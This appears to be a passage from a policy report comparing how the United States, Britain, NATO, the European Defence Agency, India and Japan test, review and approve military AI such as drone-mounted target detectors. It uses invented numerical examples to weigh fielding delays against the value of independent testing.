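The other gaps could cause problems later. If a fielded system starts recommending the wrong targets, investigators without a record of its data and model might be unable to tell a software fault from poisoned training data. A team might also treat a retrained model as a routine software update and skip the tests it needs. The same guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner, which suggests that the problem is how the rules handle AI, not the buying process as a whole.

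One analyst made all the ratings, and both systems are imaginary, so the study shows where written guidance lacks detail but not that any real programme failed as a result. Its list of principal documents omits the December 2024 manual. Including it would probably have strengthened the case for rating testing as explicit, but the missing checks would still be absent from the core instructions. The study recommends a separate track for AI within the software route, with required documents on data, retraining and human oversight. This seems sensible, since a busy team is more likely to follow a requirement that is part of the approval process than one it has to look for.

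### Fewer testers and shorter approvals

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy treats testing as one of the "blockers" that a new board can waive. In a speech that month, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, complained of committee work lasting months or years and argued that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reports. Planned spending has also grown. According to the scenario study, the department requested about $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025 and set out a $13.4 billion portfolio for autonomy and AI in fiscal 2026, though the categories are not the same.

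In May 2025 Hegseth had already ordered DOT&E, the office that checks operational tests, to shrink from 94 people to 46, arguing that some of its work was redundant and not required by law. The armed services run most operational tests themselves, and DOT&E reviews their plans and results. It reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary, so it can disclose problems that a service would rather keep quiet. A smaller office can still do this, but for fewer programmes or less thoroughly.

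In September 2026 Hegseth turned to the approval of weapons against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum he signed on 28 September, and he issued a corrected copy in November, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The memorandum isn't specifically about AI, but it affects any counter-drone system that uses AI to recognise its targets. Its main provisions are:

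- Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system.
- If tests show low or manageable risk, officials must issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while longer-term paperwork continues.
- Lawyers should generally finish a weapons review within ten days of receiving the necessary information.
- The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
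- Officials must sign a written explanation for any refusal and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work.

Under the memorandum, interim approvals still depend on test results. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the Pentagon's announcement, adds that the memorandum leaves the rules on operational use unchanged and does not permit compromises on safety. Counting delay as a risk is also right in principle, because an undefended base is in danger while officials deliberate.

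The ten-day target for lawyers runs only from when they have the information they need, so it is less drastic than it looks. For a system that uses AI, that information should include error rates under realistic conditions. If testers haven't measured them, lawyers doing a fast review can only report that the evidence is missing or ignore the gap.

Sharing results between services needs more care. Officials must use earlier approvals and test results to help commanders who face the same threat, but the same drone can be harder to recognise in a different place. A detector that worked over an empty desert might raise constant false alarms at a harbour full of gulls. The Pentagon's announcement refers to "relevant" test data and "comparable" decisions, so officials could ask for a new trial at the harbour. They would have to be willing to ask, though, and the written explanations make a refusal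 more work than an approval.

Many counter-drone systems are also exempt under Directive 3000.09 because they defend a base against objects while an operator supervises. Their main safeguard before fielding is the ordinary tests and reviews that the memorandum speeds up.

### Project Agincourt

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to set it up. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a 30 November memo that set the first deadlines. The team was to send guidance to the forces by 4 December, consult Congress about powers to buy equipment by 31 December and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The command should have an initial capability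 by 1 October 2027.

None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing, but a one-page memo about setting up a headquarters would not normally include a test plan. The decision about who judges the drones will matter more. The command's mission is to work with industry to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and adapt them during a war. If it also gets its own buying powers, one organisation could choose a drone, use it and decide whether it worked.

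Such a command could learn quickly from exercises and combat, which are more realistic than most test ranges. Testers could plant decoys in exercises so that they know exactly what the drones missed. Failure rates are much harder to measure in combat, because a crew may record a hit on a truck without learning whether it was military, and targets that a drone flew past may go unnoticed. Combat records are therefore better for finding new problems than for showing that a drone is reliable, and some of those problems will be discovered only after they have killed someone.

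### Does delay or weak testing cost more lives?

The strongest reason for fielding a system quickly is that soldiers may be dying from attacks it could stop. Long tests can also become outdated before they finish, because the enemy changes its drones and tactics. A system that passes after two years of trials may work well against the drones used when the trials began but not against current ones.

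But fielding a system early saves lives only if it works. A counter-drone system that misses most drones leaves a base nearly as exposed as it would be without one, and the commander may have sent other defences elsewhere in reliance on it. A faulty system can also attack friendly aircraft, as the Patriot did in 2003. Developers may overlook such faults or have reasons to play them down, especially when a contract depends on a deadline, so testers need to be independent.

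An invented example shows how close the choice can be. Suppose drones kill two people a month at a base, and a new system would prevent 60% of these deaths. Holding it back for three months of tests would cost:

2 × 0.6 × 3 = 3.6 lives

Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the system has a fault which will eventually make it shoot down a transport aircraft with 100 people aboard. If independent testers have an 80% chance of finding such a fault, their work saves on average:

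0.05 × 100 × 0.8 = 4 lives

Testing first is slightly better. If the chance of a fault were 3%, the tests would save only 2.4 lives, and the base should get the system at once. An official who says that delay is always worse, or that testing always comes first, is assuming something about numbers like these.

The quality of the testing matters as much as its length. If an understaffed team takes the same three months but has only a 40% chance of finding the fault, its work saves two lives while the delay loses 3.6. That is worse than testing well or not testing at all. Cutting testers can therefore make testing look like a waste of time, because the tests find less but take just as long.

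Interim approvals allow restricted use during testing, so a base need not choose between unrestricted use and none. Suppose the base uses the system during the three months only when an operator approves each shot and no friendly aircraft are nearby. If this prevents half as many deaths as unrestricted use would, waiting leads to 1.8 additional deaths instead of 3.6, and the testers can still find the fault before unrestricted use begins. This works only if the restrictions keep friendly aircraft safe, so testers should check the restrictions first.

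The approval also has to expire. By the end of the three months the base will depend on the system, and switching it off because the tests are unfinished will look reckless. An official who refuses an extension must sign an explanation for the refusal, so interim approvals could easily become permanent without anyone deciding that they should. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by naming, in each approval, the remaining tests and the official who will lose the authority to extend it if those tests are not finished.

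## What do Britain, NATO and European states require?

Britain requires its defence staff to define, test and monitor the AI they build or buy, and the riskiest projects need approval from a top civil servant or a minister. The rules set no maximum failure rate, and outsiders cannot tell whether a particular project follows them. NATO's members have agreed on principles and the European Defence Agency has published advice, but neither creates an enforceable duty to test.

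Britain's main text is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which is an internal Ministry of Defence directive rather than a law. The ministry also has a plan, last updated in January 2026, for changing how it tests equipment.

| Document | Whom it binds | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| JSP 936, Part 1 | All Ministry of Defence staff, and suppliers only through their contracts | The rules, and a public summary of how parts of the ministry apply them |
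| British test and evaluation plan | Nobody, because it consists of aims and proposals | The plan |
| NATO's principles of responsible use | Member states, as a political commitment | The principles |
| European Defence Agency white paper | Nobody | The advice |

### What JSP 936 covers

The directive applies to AI that the ministry develops or buys for a specific defence need, from target recognition to a language model that helps with personnel work. It excludes search engines, predictive text and, where the risk is low, office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot. Its scope is broader than that of the American directive on autonomous weapons, which does not cover decision support systems, or the Pentagon's manual on operational testing, which does not cover generative AI.

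"Must" marks a compulsory step and "should" marks good practice. A team must produce separate data for training, testing and verification, and "should", where possible, collect the verification data separately. It could therefore comply by splitting one summer's footage into three sets, though it would learn little about how the system performs in another summer.

Teams that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it, but they must assess and manage the extra risk. The cover note calls much of the directive an "aiming point" because many supporting tools did not exist yet.

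The directive puts five principles into practice, which the ministry adopted in 2022:

- Human-centricity: teams assess a system's good and bad effects on everyone it touches, including the targets of military action.
- Responsibility: named people answer for each part of a system's life, such as the correctness of its training data.
- Understanding: everyone who deals with the system knows enough about it to do so responsibly.
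- Bias and harm mitigation: those in charge look for unintended bias and harm and act to reduce them.
- Reliability: the system is demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

These resemble the Pentagon's principles. The Ministry of Defence is unusually frank about the third, accepting that nobody may be able to explain an individual output of a learned model. It relies instead on testing, which can show how risky the system is overall. It also declines to list forbidden systems, and holds that almost any concept could comply if built the right way.

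### One detector, from idea to front line

Suppose the British Army wants the drone-mounted detector to find vehicles for its gunners. Asgard, a real programme, has a similar purpose. In January 2026 the Ministry of Defence named 26 companies that will develop decision-support software for it, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026).

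The project begins by taking legal advice and identifying the Army's Responsible AI Senior Officer. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior leader to this role. The officer must ensure that competent people are responsible for the data, the tests and the eventual use. If the project is large or ethically risky, it should also have an ethics manager and an independent ethics check.

The team then rates the project's ethical risk by considering how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. The rating decides who has to approve the project:

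| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's Second Permanent Under Secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body that oversees all of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The Army, which may delegate the decision |

The Ministry of Defence bases approval on residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. The detector's main safeguard is the analysts who check its alerts. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 495 civilian objects, of which careful analysts left 99 on the list and hurried ones left 297. A team that assumes careful analysts might rate the risk as moderate, so the Army could approve its own project. If the team assumed hurried analysts, the risk might be rated major and the project would go to a committee outside the Army.

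It makes sense to use residual risk because almost any weapon looks dangerous without its safeguards. A rating that ignored them would send nearly every project to senior officials, who would have little time for each. But nobody can know at the outset how many false alerts the analysts will reject, because the detector doesn't exist yet. The directive requires a new assessment when material changes to a project's scope or outputs alter the risk. The Army should also reassess the detector once a trial has measured that number.

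The team next defines the operating envelope and sets performance targets. The directive gives no figures, but it requires confidence in proportion to the risk of failure and suggests that performing at least as well as the existing method may be enough.

Even showing that a detector matches human analysts takes some work. Suppose exercises have established that analysts without the detector miss 10% of vehicles. If the detector misses 30 vehicles in 300 independent passes, it seems to match them, but its true miss rate could be between about 7% and 14%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10% would require no more than 21 misses in those 300 passes. The detector and the analysts could also have the same average miss rate but make different errors, for example if the detector misses every vehicle under netting and the analysts do not.

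Developers train the model on the first set of data and use the second to decide when it has learned enough. A separate team verifies the result with the third set. Rare vehicles may need a larger share of the examples than they have of real traffic, and the team must record where all the data came from.

These records will matter if the footage comes from Ukraine. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (War on the Rocks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. Before the Army uses foreign data or models, its senior officer must be satisfied that they comply with British policy. A record of the source helps with this, but it can't show that the footage is free of deception.

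A model is also classified at least as highly as its training data. A detector trained on secret footage would therefore be classified secret or higher, which would make it harder to put on drones that the enemy may capture.

Testing must cover the whole operating envelope, including its edges, and show that the detector behaves safely outside it. If the Army approved the detector for April to October, testers would have to show that it responds safely to early snow, for example by warning the analysts. After each retraining, testers must check the old behaviour as well as the new.

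The ministry's ordinary rules on quality, safety and security apply too. Quality staff check that the team has followed the requirements on safety, security, ethics and version control. Engineers look for hazards that the AI introduces, including faulty data, and add them to the safety case for the whole system. They may also have to meet two defence standards. The one for safety-related software addresses machine learning but no other kind of AI, so a team with a rule-based planner might have to work out some requirements for itself.

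Security analysis must cover poisoned data and misleading inputs as well as ordinary hacking, and should cover the supply chain. The team reports any remaining weakness to the risk owner, the person who has to manage it. The team must also make the supplier demonstrate competence and justify confidence in any third-party components. However, the Ministry of Defence only recommends that contracts consider access to data and algorithms, so a team could comply and still lack the access it needs to investigate a failure.

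Once the detector is in service, staff must monitor its performance and operating conditions as often as the context requires. If it behaves outside acceptable limits, the unit must stop using it until the appropriate official has reviewed it. Documents produced with the help of AI must say so. A lawyer reading a file about a truck would then know that software had labelled the truck, and could ask for the error rate.

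The ministry must not adopt the AI if vague requirements or unpredictable behaviour make assurance too uncertain for the intended use.

### How the directive works in practice

By October 2025, 17 organisations, from the armed services to the UK Hydrographic Office, had a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). These officers make sure that others have suitable procedures for developing, testing and certifying systems, but do not do that work themselves. Each organisation must also send the Second Permanent Under Secretary an annual statement, with evidence that an auditor could check.

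The public summary of these statements reports that over half the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Every statement mentioned the shortage of qualified people, which the summary describes as the most significant challenge. Some technical experts supported the senior officer on top of their normal jobs. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms.

The Ministry of Defence concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity. Readers can't check this because the summary omits how many AI projects exist, how teams rated them and whether anyone has halted one. The shortage of experts also gives some reason to doubt the conclusion, since an organisation with too few of them may not recognise weak evidence.

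Outsiders can't see how teams arrive at their risk ratings either. The toolkit for rating ethical risk is in the second part of JSP 936, which is not publicly available, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for a set of ethics cards made with Dstl, the British defence laboratory. Even someone who knew everything about the detector would struggle to tell whether it should be rated major or severe. The Defence AI Centre, the ministry's central AI body, has published a practical handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon considers an important indication of how the ministry expects suppliers to design systems and provide evidence.

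*AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026), by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, examines the requirements of JSP 936 and identifies eight areas of difficulty, including whether the evidence and arguments are adequate, how teams manage evidence, how people and AI interact, and ethics. According to an AI-generated summary, PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, the paper concludes that the directive provides a foundation but needs better methods, guidance and organisational capabilities. Because the paper relies on interpreting the directive's text, it is better evidence of where projects are likely to struggle than of how often they do. The senior officers' complaints about skills do support its findings.

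Contracts are another weak point. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that Britain has no separate route for buying software or AI, and that the directive's monitoring requirements do not yet lead to concrete contract terms. A brigade might see from its monitoring that a detector is missing more vehicles each month, yet have no contract term requiring the supplier to retrain it by a set date.

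The ministry could hire outside firms to make up for its lack of experts. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, a briefing paper from the research centres CETaS and CSEP, used interviews and focus groups to examine the market for such services. techUK's summary of the findings, published under the same title, reports that both supply and demand are limited. These limits could reinforce each other, since firms are unlikely to train specialists without customers, and project managers are unlikely to budget for a service that few firms offer.

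techUK, which represents technology companies, wants the whole of British defence to recognise the Defence AI Centre as the single authority for AI assurance. This would spare suppliers from satisfying 17 organisations that may each read the directive differently. But the government's 2026 Defence Investment Plan describes the centre as the "enduring centre for AI delivery", according to techUK's *DefTech and the DIP*. If the same body had to deliver AI quickly and decide whether it was good enough, its assurance staff would need protection from its delivery targets.

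The plan also gives £100 million to a task force that will work in sprints of six to nine months on projects such as AI-enabled drone swarms. A team could complete JSP 936's paperwork in that time, but it would have trouble testing a system in every season. The rules may also change soon. The plan promises new policy frameworks for "Dependable AI" and "Responsible Use of AI", and JSP 936 calls for a review at least every two years, so the November 2024 version is due for one by November 2026.

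### Coaching instead of examining

Future Advantage Through Evaluation, the UK Ministry of Defence's plan for test and evaluation, lists AI, autonomy and software-defined systems as one of twelve threats to the way Britain tests equipment. Its main remedy is to combine simulation and test ranges with data from equipment in the field. For example, the detector's drones already record video on exercises, and testers could use it if somebody stored it in a form they could find and read.

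To make this possible, the ministry wants common data rules, better links between ranges and simulators, and test equipment that can travel with a unit. It also plans to create an innovation fund and help regulators with digital evidence. The plan does not specify numbers of trials or pass marks.

The larger change is that testing would become less of a separate check that equipment must pass before acceptance and would continue throughout the equipment's life. The ministry describes this change in the testers' role as a shift "from testing performance to coaching it".

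A tester who worked with the detector's developer every week might discover its weakness with netting a year before a formal trial would reveal it. But that tester would be a poor judge of the finished version, having helped to choose the fixes and perhaps shown the developer some of the test images. The ministry can get both early feedback and an independent assessment if a separate team makes the final judgment on data that neither the tester nor the developer has seen. JSP 936's requirement for separate verification data would help, provided that nobody relaxes it to make collaboration easier.

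### May a British weapon choose its own targets?

At the end of May 2026, the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that defence ministers were re-examining whether people should always choose the targets of lethal weapons. Some officials wanted to make human involvement optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop, but that forces "must have the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". He argued that Britain's adversaries would not feel bound to keep a human in the loop. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* relayed the story on 1 June 2026.

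Carns insisted that his view was consistent with existing policy, and the wording does not clearly rule it out. The 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but it does not explicitly require a person to approve each target. According to Carns, some British missiles already fly ahead, identify targets and strike them.

JSP 936 bases British policy on "meaningful human control", the standard that campaigners want and the United States avoids. It requires people to exercise this control through "context-appropriate human involvement". The first phrase sounds stricter, but it depends on the second, which is vaguer. An officer who approves an area, an hour and a type of vehicle before launch could claim to satisfy both.

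Other official statements suggest that the policy is not changing. In 2024 Britain told the United Nations that it had no weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement and did not intend to develop any. Luke Pollard, another defence minister, told Parliament that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must allow for human involvement, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. The Financial Times report is good evidence of a debate within the government, but it does not show that Britain has adopted a new policy. In February 2026 the government began reviewing its rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems, and that review could lead to a new policy.

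If ministers made human involvement optional, the detector's error rate would matter much more, because without analysts, every civilian object it wrongly flagged could become a target. The project could no longer count the analysts as a safeguard, so its risk rating should rise and the decision should move to the top of the ministry.

### NATO's principles and the certificate

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use with its AI strategy in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The Ministry of Defence describes its own principles as closely aligned with NATO's. NATO's principles give allies a shared vocabulary, but the reliability principle doesn't specify how many trials a tester should run.

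A certification standard could fill that gap. In November 2024 NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing one for responsible AI, along with good practice for managing risk, and Britain said the results would inform JSP 936.

Allies would gain most from a certificate when they share equipment. When Britain borrows a foreign detector, the senior officer of the organisation that will use it must be satisfied that the detector meets British policy and must obtain a statement of ethical assurance. If every ally asks its own questions, the developer has to answer similar ones many times. A common certificate could replace much of this work, but only if it stated the detector's operating envelope and the version tested.

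### The European Defence Agency's white paper

The European Defence Agency, which supports military cooperation between EU states, published its white paper on trustworthy AI on 9 May 2025 as "food for thought". Defence ministries may use it as a reference for research, and companies may use it to plan products, but neither has to follow it. Ten of its 16 authors worked for companies, including Airbus, Thales and MBDA, which sell equipment to these ministries. These ten know how engineers build such systems, but they also have an interest in requirements that their firms can meet.

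Its engineering lifecycle is W-shaped. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They divide the system's requirements into requirements for its parts on the way down, then test the parts and finally the whole system on the way up. The W joins two Vs because engineers usually develop a learned model on one computer and run it on another.

For the drone-mounted detector, the first V would take place on the developer's machines, called the host platform, where the team would turn requirements into data, train the model and verify it. The second V would take place on the target platform, the small computer inside the drone. Engineers would convert the model to run there, test it again and then check it as part of the whole drone.

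The second round of tests can catch errors that the first cannot. Suppose the detector finds 960 of 1,000 test vehicles on the developer's machine, which meets the army's requirement of 95%. Engineers then compress the model to fit it onto the drone, and it finds only 910 of the same vehicles. Anyone relying on the first result would deploy a detector that misses more than twice as many vehicles as they expect. JSP 936 addresses the same risk by requiring teams to analyse any differences between the computer they tested on and the one they will use.

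The white paper draws mostly on civilian work. Of the ten standards bodies and projects it reviews as relevant, seven are civilian, among them NIST, the European standards committee on AI, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and a joint European and American group on AI in aviation. The other three concern defence, including a paper on the responsible use of AI in FCAS, a French, German and Spanish fighter programme.

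Aviation is a sensible model because its engineers have long had to satisfy a regulator before an aircraft may carry passengers. But they can treat hazards such as weather as unintentional, while a military system also faces enemies who try to deceive it. The European Defence Agency therefore distinguishes civilian from military operating envelopes and treats deception of the model as a separate problem. An army that adopted the W-shaped lifecycle would still have to add tests against an enemy, at least in the second V, where the complete drone is available to attack.

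In 2025 the agency recommended more shared European work on defence AI, including a risk management framework, a repository of known risks, a standard way to evaluate general-purpose models and a plan for defence standards. It also set out requirements for test facilities. The EU's AI Act exempts systems developed solely for military use, so any duty to adopt these measures would probably have to come from national defence ministries.

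## What have India, China and other states adopted?

India and Japan each have a framework for deciding whether military AI is trustworthy. India launched its framework in October 2024, and the public description lists five principles but no risk levels, tests or pass marks. Under Japan's more specific guideline of June 2025, the defence ministry is to cancel a project if the planned weapon would be unlawful or would use lethal force without any human involvement. Neither framework is a law. Much less is confirmed about the rules in Australia, South Korea, China, Israel and Russia.

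### India's five principles

General Anil Chauhan, India's Chief of Defence Staff, launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework on 17 October 2024. The Scientific Analysis Group of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the defence ministry's research arm, wrote the framework.

According to the official announcement, which DRDO (2024) reprinted in its newsletter, ETAI consists of a framework and guidelines. The framework sets out principles and criteria for judging a system against them. The guidelines list measures developers should take while building the system so that it meets the criteria.

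The principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The announcement neither defines them nor lists the criteria, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what evaluators must examine. For the drone-mounted detector, they might ask questions like these invented ones:

| Principle | Possible question about the detector |
|---|---|
| Reliability and robustness | How many tanks does it miss in each season? |
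| Safety and security | Could someone have tampered with its training images? |
| Transparency | Can an investigator find out which data went into this version? |
| Fairness | Does it mistake one community's pickup trucks for fighters' trucks more often than another's? |
| Privacy | Does the stored footage identify people who have nothing to do with the fighting? |

The American, British and NATO lists do not name privacy as a principle. All three include responsibility, and the American and NATO lists also include governability. India's list names neither, though ETAI's unpublished criteria may cover both under safety. Going by the public description alone, a detector could satisfy all five principles without anyone being responsible for checking its alerts.

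### What "risk-based" might mean

Suma Varughese, a senior DRDO scientist, described ETAI at the launch as a "risk-based assessment framework" for defence. In such a framework, evaluators normally ask for more evidence when a failure could do more harm. The announcement doesn't specify how many risk levels ETAI has, who assigns them or what evidence each requires.

Those details could greatly change the amount of testing required. Suppose evaluators wanted 95% confidence that a low-risk system fails in under 10% of uses and a high-risk one in under 1%. The zero-failure rule would require 29 trials without a failure for the low-risk system and 299 for the high-risk one. A company that expected the low-risk test but faced the high-risk one would have budgeted for about a tenth of the trials it needed.

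The full framework does not seem to be readily available to the public, and IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, repeats the announcement's description. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy could learn from detailed test results which conditions cause a system to make errors. But a government can publish its procedure without the results, as Britain does with the first part of JSP 936.

### ETAI in use

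The public evidence that ETAI is in use is mostly officials mentioning it. In February 2026 Chandrika Kaushik, a director general at DRDO, said the organisation had also developed a second framework, with guidelines for verifying and validating AI. Business Standard's *DRDO DG Chandrika Kaushik stresses need for indigenous AI in defence sector* quotes her as saying that DRDO now puts AI into "almost every solution" it develops, wherever there is data to analyse. IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026) reports that an Indian delegate told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026 that India had a domestic framework for evaluating the trustworthiness of defence AI. Neither official said how many systems evaluators had assessed or whether any had failed.

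Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026) reports that Sarvam, an Indian AI company, will build and deploy applications for the armed forces' operations, training and decision support. These applications may be a large test of the ETAI framework, but it is unclear whether they must pass an ETAI assessment before deployment.

Kaushik also argued that India cannot depend on foreign AI models in defence, because it has to be "very sure about the trustworthiness" of what it adopts. Buying from an Indian company could help testers, since the ministry can more easily insist on seeing the training data and the model's weights. It would also reduce the risk that a foreign supplier withdraws the product. An Indian model still needs as many trials as a foreign one, because being made in India doesn't improve how accurately it distinguishes tanks from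 trucks.

### Can anyone enforce ETAI?

Gowri (2025), in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, argues that India's defence AI lacks "explicit, enforceable" rules. Gowri, a researcher at an Indian think tank on air power, finds that the armed forces rely on internal practice instead of legislation, and that organisations face no statutory penalty for ignoring the framework. India has a Defence AI Council, which gives strategic guidance, and a Defence AI Project Agency, which helps implement it. But money and skilled people are scarce, and each defence organisation builds its own AI.

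The article shows that India lacks a means of enforcing ETAI, but it gives no example of a project that ignored the framework. Besides legislation, India could use purchase contracts to enforce it. Gowri notes that India's procedure for buying defence equipment already covers projects whose main product is the output of an AI system. If the ministry wrote ETAI's criteria into those contracts, it could refuse to accept or pay for a system that failed them.

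Varughese said DRDO would play a key role in implementing ETAI, but DRDO also develops military AI, so it may end up assessing its own products. An evaluator from the same organisation would understand the system well but have reasons to be lenient. The army or air force could guard against this by keeping its own secret test set.

*The Economic Times* reported on a proposal for India's National Aerospace Testing Establishment, which would oversee the testing of all military aircraft, drones and airborne weapons and keep the flight-test data in one place. These data could show whether a new version of a drone's software performs worse than the old one. However, the proposal would bring DRDO and the state-owned aircraft maker into the same body as the armed forces, so it would not by itself separate testers from developers.

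Gowri would reduce human involvement in stages. People would first take part in each decision, then supervise, and finally step back once the system had proved accurate and safe enough. That order is sensible, but Gowri doesn't specify how accurate a system must be to move to the next stage. Without a threshold agreed in advance, an army under pressure could decide that whatever accuracy its system achieves is enough.

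### How Japan sorts systems by risk

Japan's Ministry of Defense issued its *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) on 6 June 2025. The guideline covers machine-learning systems from the first concept to the end of development, and mainly concerns prototypes. According to the ministry's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025), it is meant to manage risk across the ministry's research projects and to let companies know what to expect if they take part.

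The first step under Japan's guidelines is to classify the system by risk. A system is low-risk if the AI's output does not affect any function with destructive capability. The office running the project assesses low-risk systems itself, at ordinary progress meetings. The Japan News' *Japan Govt Unveils Guidelines for Managing AI-Incorporated Defense Systems* (2025) gives missile launches in which AI helps to identify the target as an example where the output does affect such a function.

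A system that affects such a function goes to a legal and policy review before the project starts. The ministry labels it high-risk and sends it to a technical review only if it passes. In Japan, "high-risk" therefore describes a weapon that officials have already found acceptable in principle.

The detector's risk rating depends on where officials draw the boundary of the system. If the detector steers a missile, it affects a destructive function. If it flies on an unarmed drone and adds trucks to a list, and gunners elsewhere fire at the trucks, its effect on a destructive function is less clear. The guideline's test covers destructive functions "within the system in which the equipment is included". A project office could argue that the guns belong to another system and assess the detector itself. In the earlier example, hurried analysts left 297 civilian objects on such a list, so a low-risk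 label could be badly wrong. Officials could avoid this by treating any weapon that will regularly receive the detector's output as part of the system.

### When Japan stops a project

The legal and policy review can end a project if the weapon could not be used lawfully, for example because it is inherently indiscriminate, or if it would be an autonomous weapon "with lethal force that operates completely without human involvement". To judge lawfulness, reviewers ask whether the concept allows for attacking only military objectives, avoiding excessive civilian harm and taking precautions before and during an attack.

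The word "completely" is open to interpretation. If an officer approves an area, an hour and a type of vehicle, and a drone then finds and attacks vehicles by itself, the drone has not operated completely without a person. But it could still fit The Japan News's description of the banned weapons as those in which no human takes part in selecting targets or deciding which to attack. The guideline also calls for "an appropriate level of human judgment" within a responsible chain of command, and reviewers might reject the drone on that basis. They would then have to judge what is appropriate, as American officials do under Directive 3000.09.

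The guideline presents this second ground as Japan's current policy, which the government may revise as international discussions develop. The first ground is based on existing law, so a policy change alone could not remove it.

Projects already under way in June 2025 are a partial exception, because the ministry decides case by case how the guideline applies to them. These projects may make up much of the current programme. *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), a ministry summary, gives four examples of the ministry's research, including AI for drones, which runs from fiscal 2022 to 2027, and an uncrewed combat support vessel, which runs from fiscal 2024 to 2030.

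### Japan's technical review

For a high-risk system, reviewers check seven requirements: human responsibility, operators' understanding, fairness, verifiability and transparency, reliability and validity, safety, and compliance with the law. They do so at several points, including before the project starts, design approval, testing and entry into operation. The review before operation can catch weaknesses that appear only in testing.

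On reliability, reviewers ask whether testers used several measures of performance and whether developers considered data that imitate operating conditions at every stage. They also check security controls and whether the AI could make connected equipment less reliable. The guideline calls for "acceptable levels" but gives no pass marks, so reviewers decide what is acceptable.

An appendix suggests tools, most of them free software, from a collection published by the Pentagon's AI office. One gives each answer a confidence score and also scores how unusual the input is. Another checks for data drift and unfamiliar inputs. These tools are useful starting points, but detectors of unfamiliar inputs have so far done poorly on single images.

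The appendix also lists a nine-question test of how much people trust a system. To prevent excessive reliance, as the guideline requires, reviewers would have to compare the answers with the system's measured accuracy, because the answers alone can't show whether that trust is calibrated.

The guideline recommends lending prototypes to military units, which try them out and report problems for developers to fix. This should reveal practical faults early, such as a display that soldiers misread. The units take over responsibility for managing the risks only after testers have verified that the risks are acceptable. But the guideline lists cancellation as a consequence of failing the legal and policy review, not of a poor technical result, so a lawful weapon that performs badly might go back for more work.

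### The ministry checks itself

The defence ministry conducts both reviews in internal meetings, and outside AI experts advise on the technical one. The Japanese news agency Jiji Press questions how objective this can be in *ＡＩ兵器審査、客観性が課題* ("Objectivity a Problem for AI Weapons Reviews"). It reports that the ministry makes the final decision on every project. The foreign ministry, which takes part in international talks on autonomous weapons, has no role in the reviews, though the defence ministry says the two regularly share their views.

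Internal reviewers can see secret designs and understand how the forces would use a weapon, but they may also work for the people who want the project to succeed. The ministry could reduce that problem without revealing secrets by giving a security-cleared outside expert the right to record a formal objection, which the minister would have to answer.

Reviewers also depend on what companies show them. The Japan News reports that the ministry will require contractors to disclose their algorithms. According to Jiji Press, the ministry may also ask for training data, but its guideline has no legal force, so officials were considering adding disclosure terms to contracts. Companies regard their algorithms and training data as valuable property. If the ministry signed a contract before agreeing on access with the company, reviewers would have little to inspect.

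### Japan's new Defence AI Vision

On 27 November 2026 Japan's defence ministry replaced its 2024 policy on AI with a Defence AI Vision. The earlier policy said "human involvement must be ensured", while the new one says "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility". The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* reports that the Vision also tells staff not to accept AI recommendations blindly and warns against depending too heavily on one product or supplier.

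The new wording is stronger about who is to blame, but it doesn't obviously require more of that person, since a commander can bear ultimate responsibility for a strike that nobody examined. The ban on blind acceptance is more useful, because testers can plant errors and measure how often staff reject them.

The Vision also requires operational deployment to comply with international humanitarian law, while the guideline does not extend beyond the research stage. It is still unclear how the ministry will test systems in service. Defence minister Shinjiro Koizumi promised an implementation plan, according to the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV's *Nhật Bản công bố "Tầm nhìn AI Quốc phòng"*.

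### China and the remaining states

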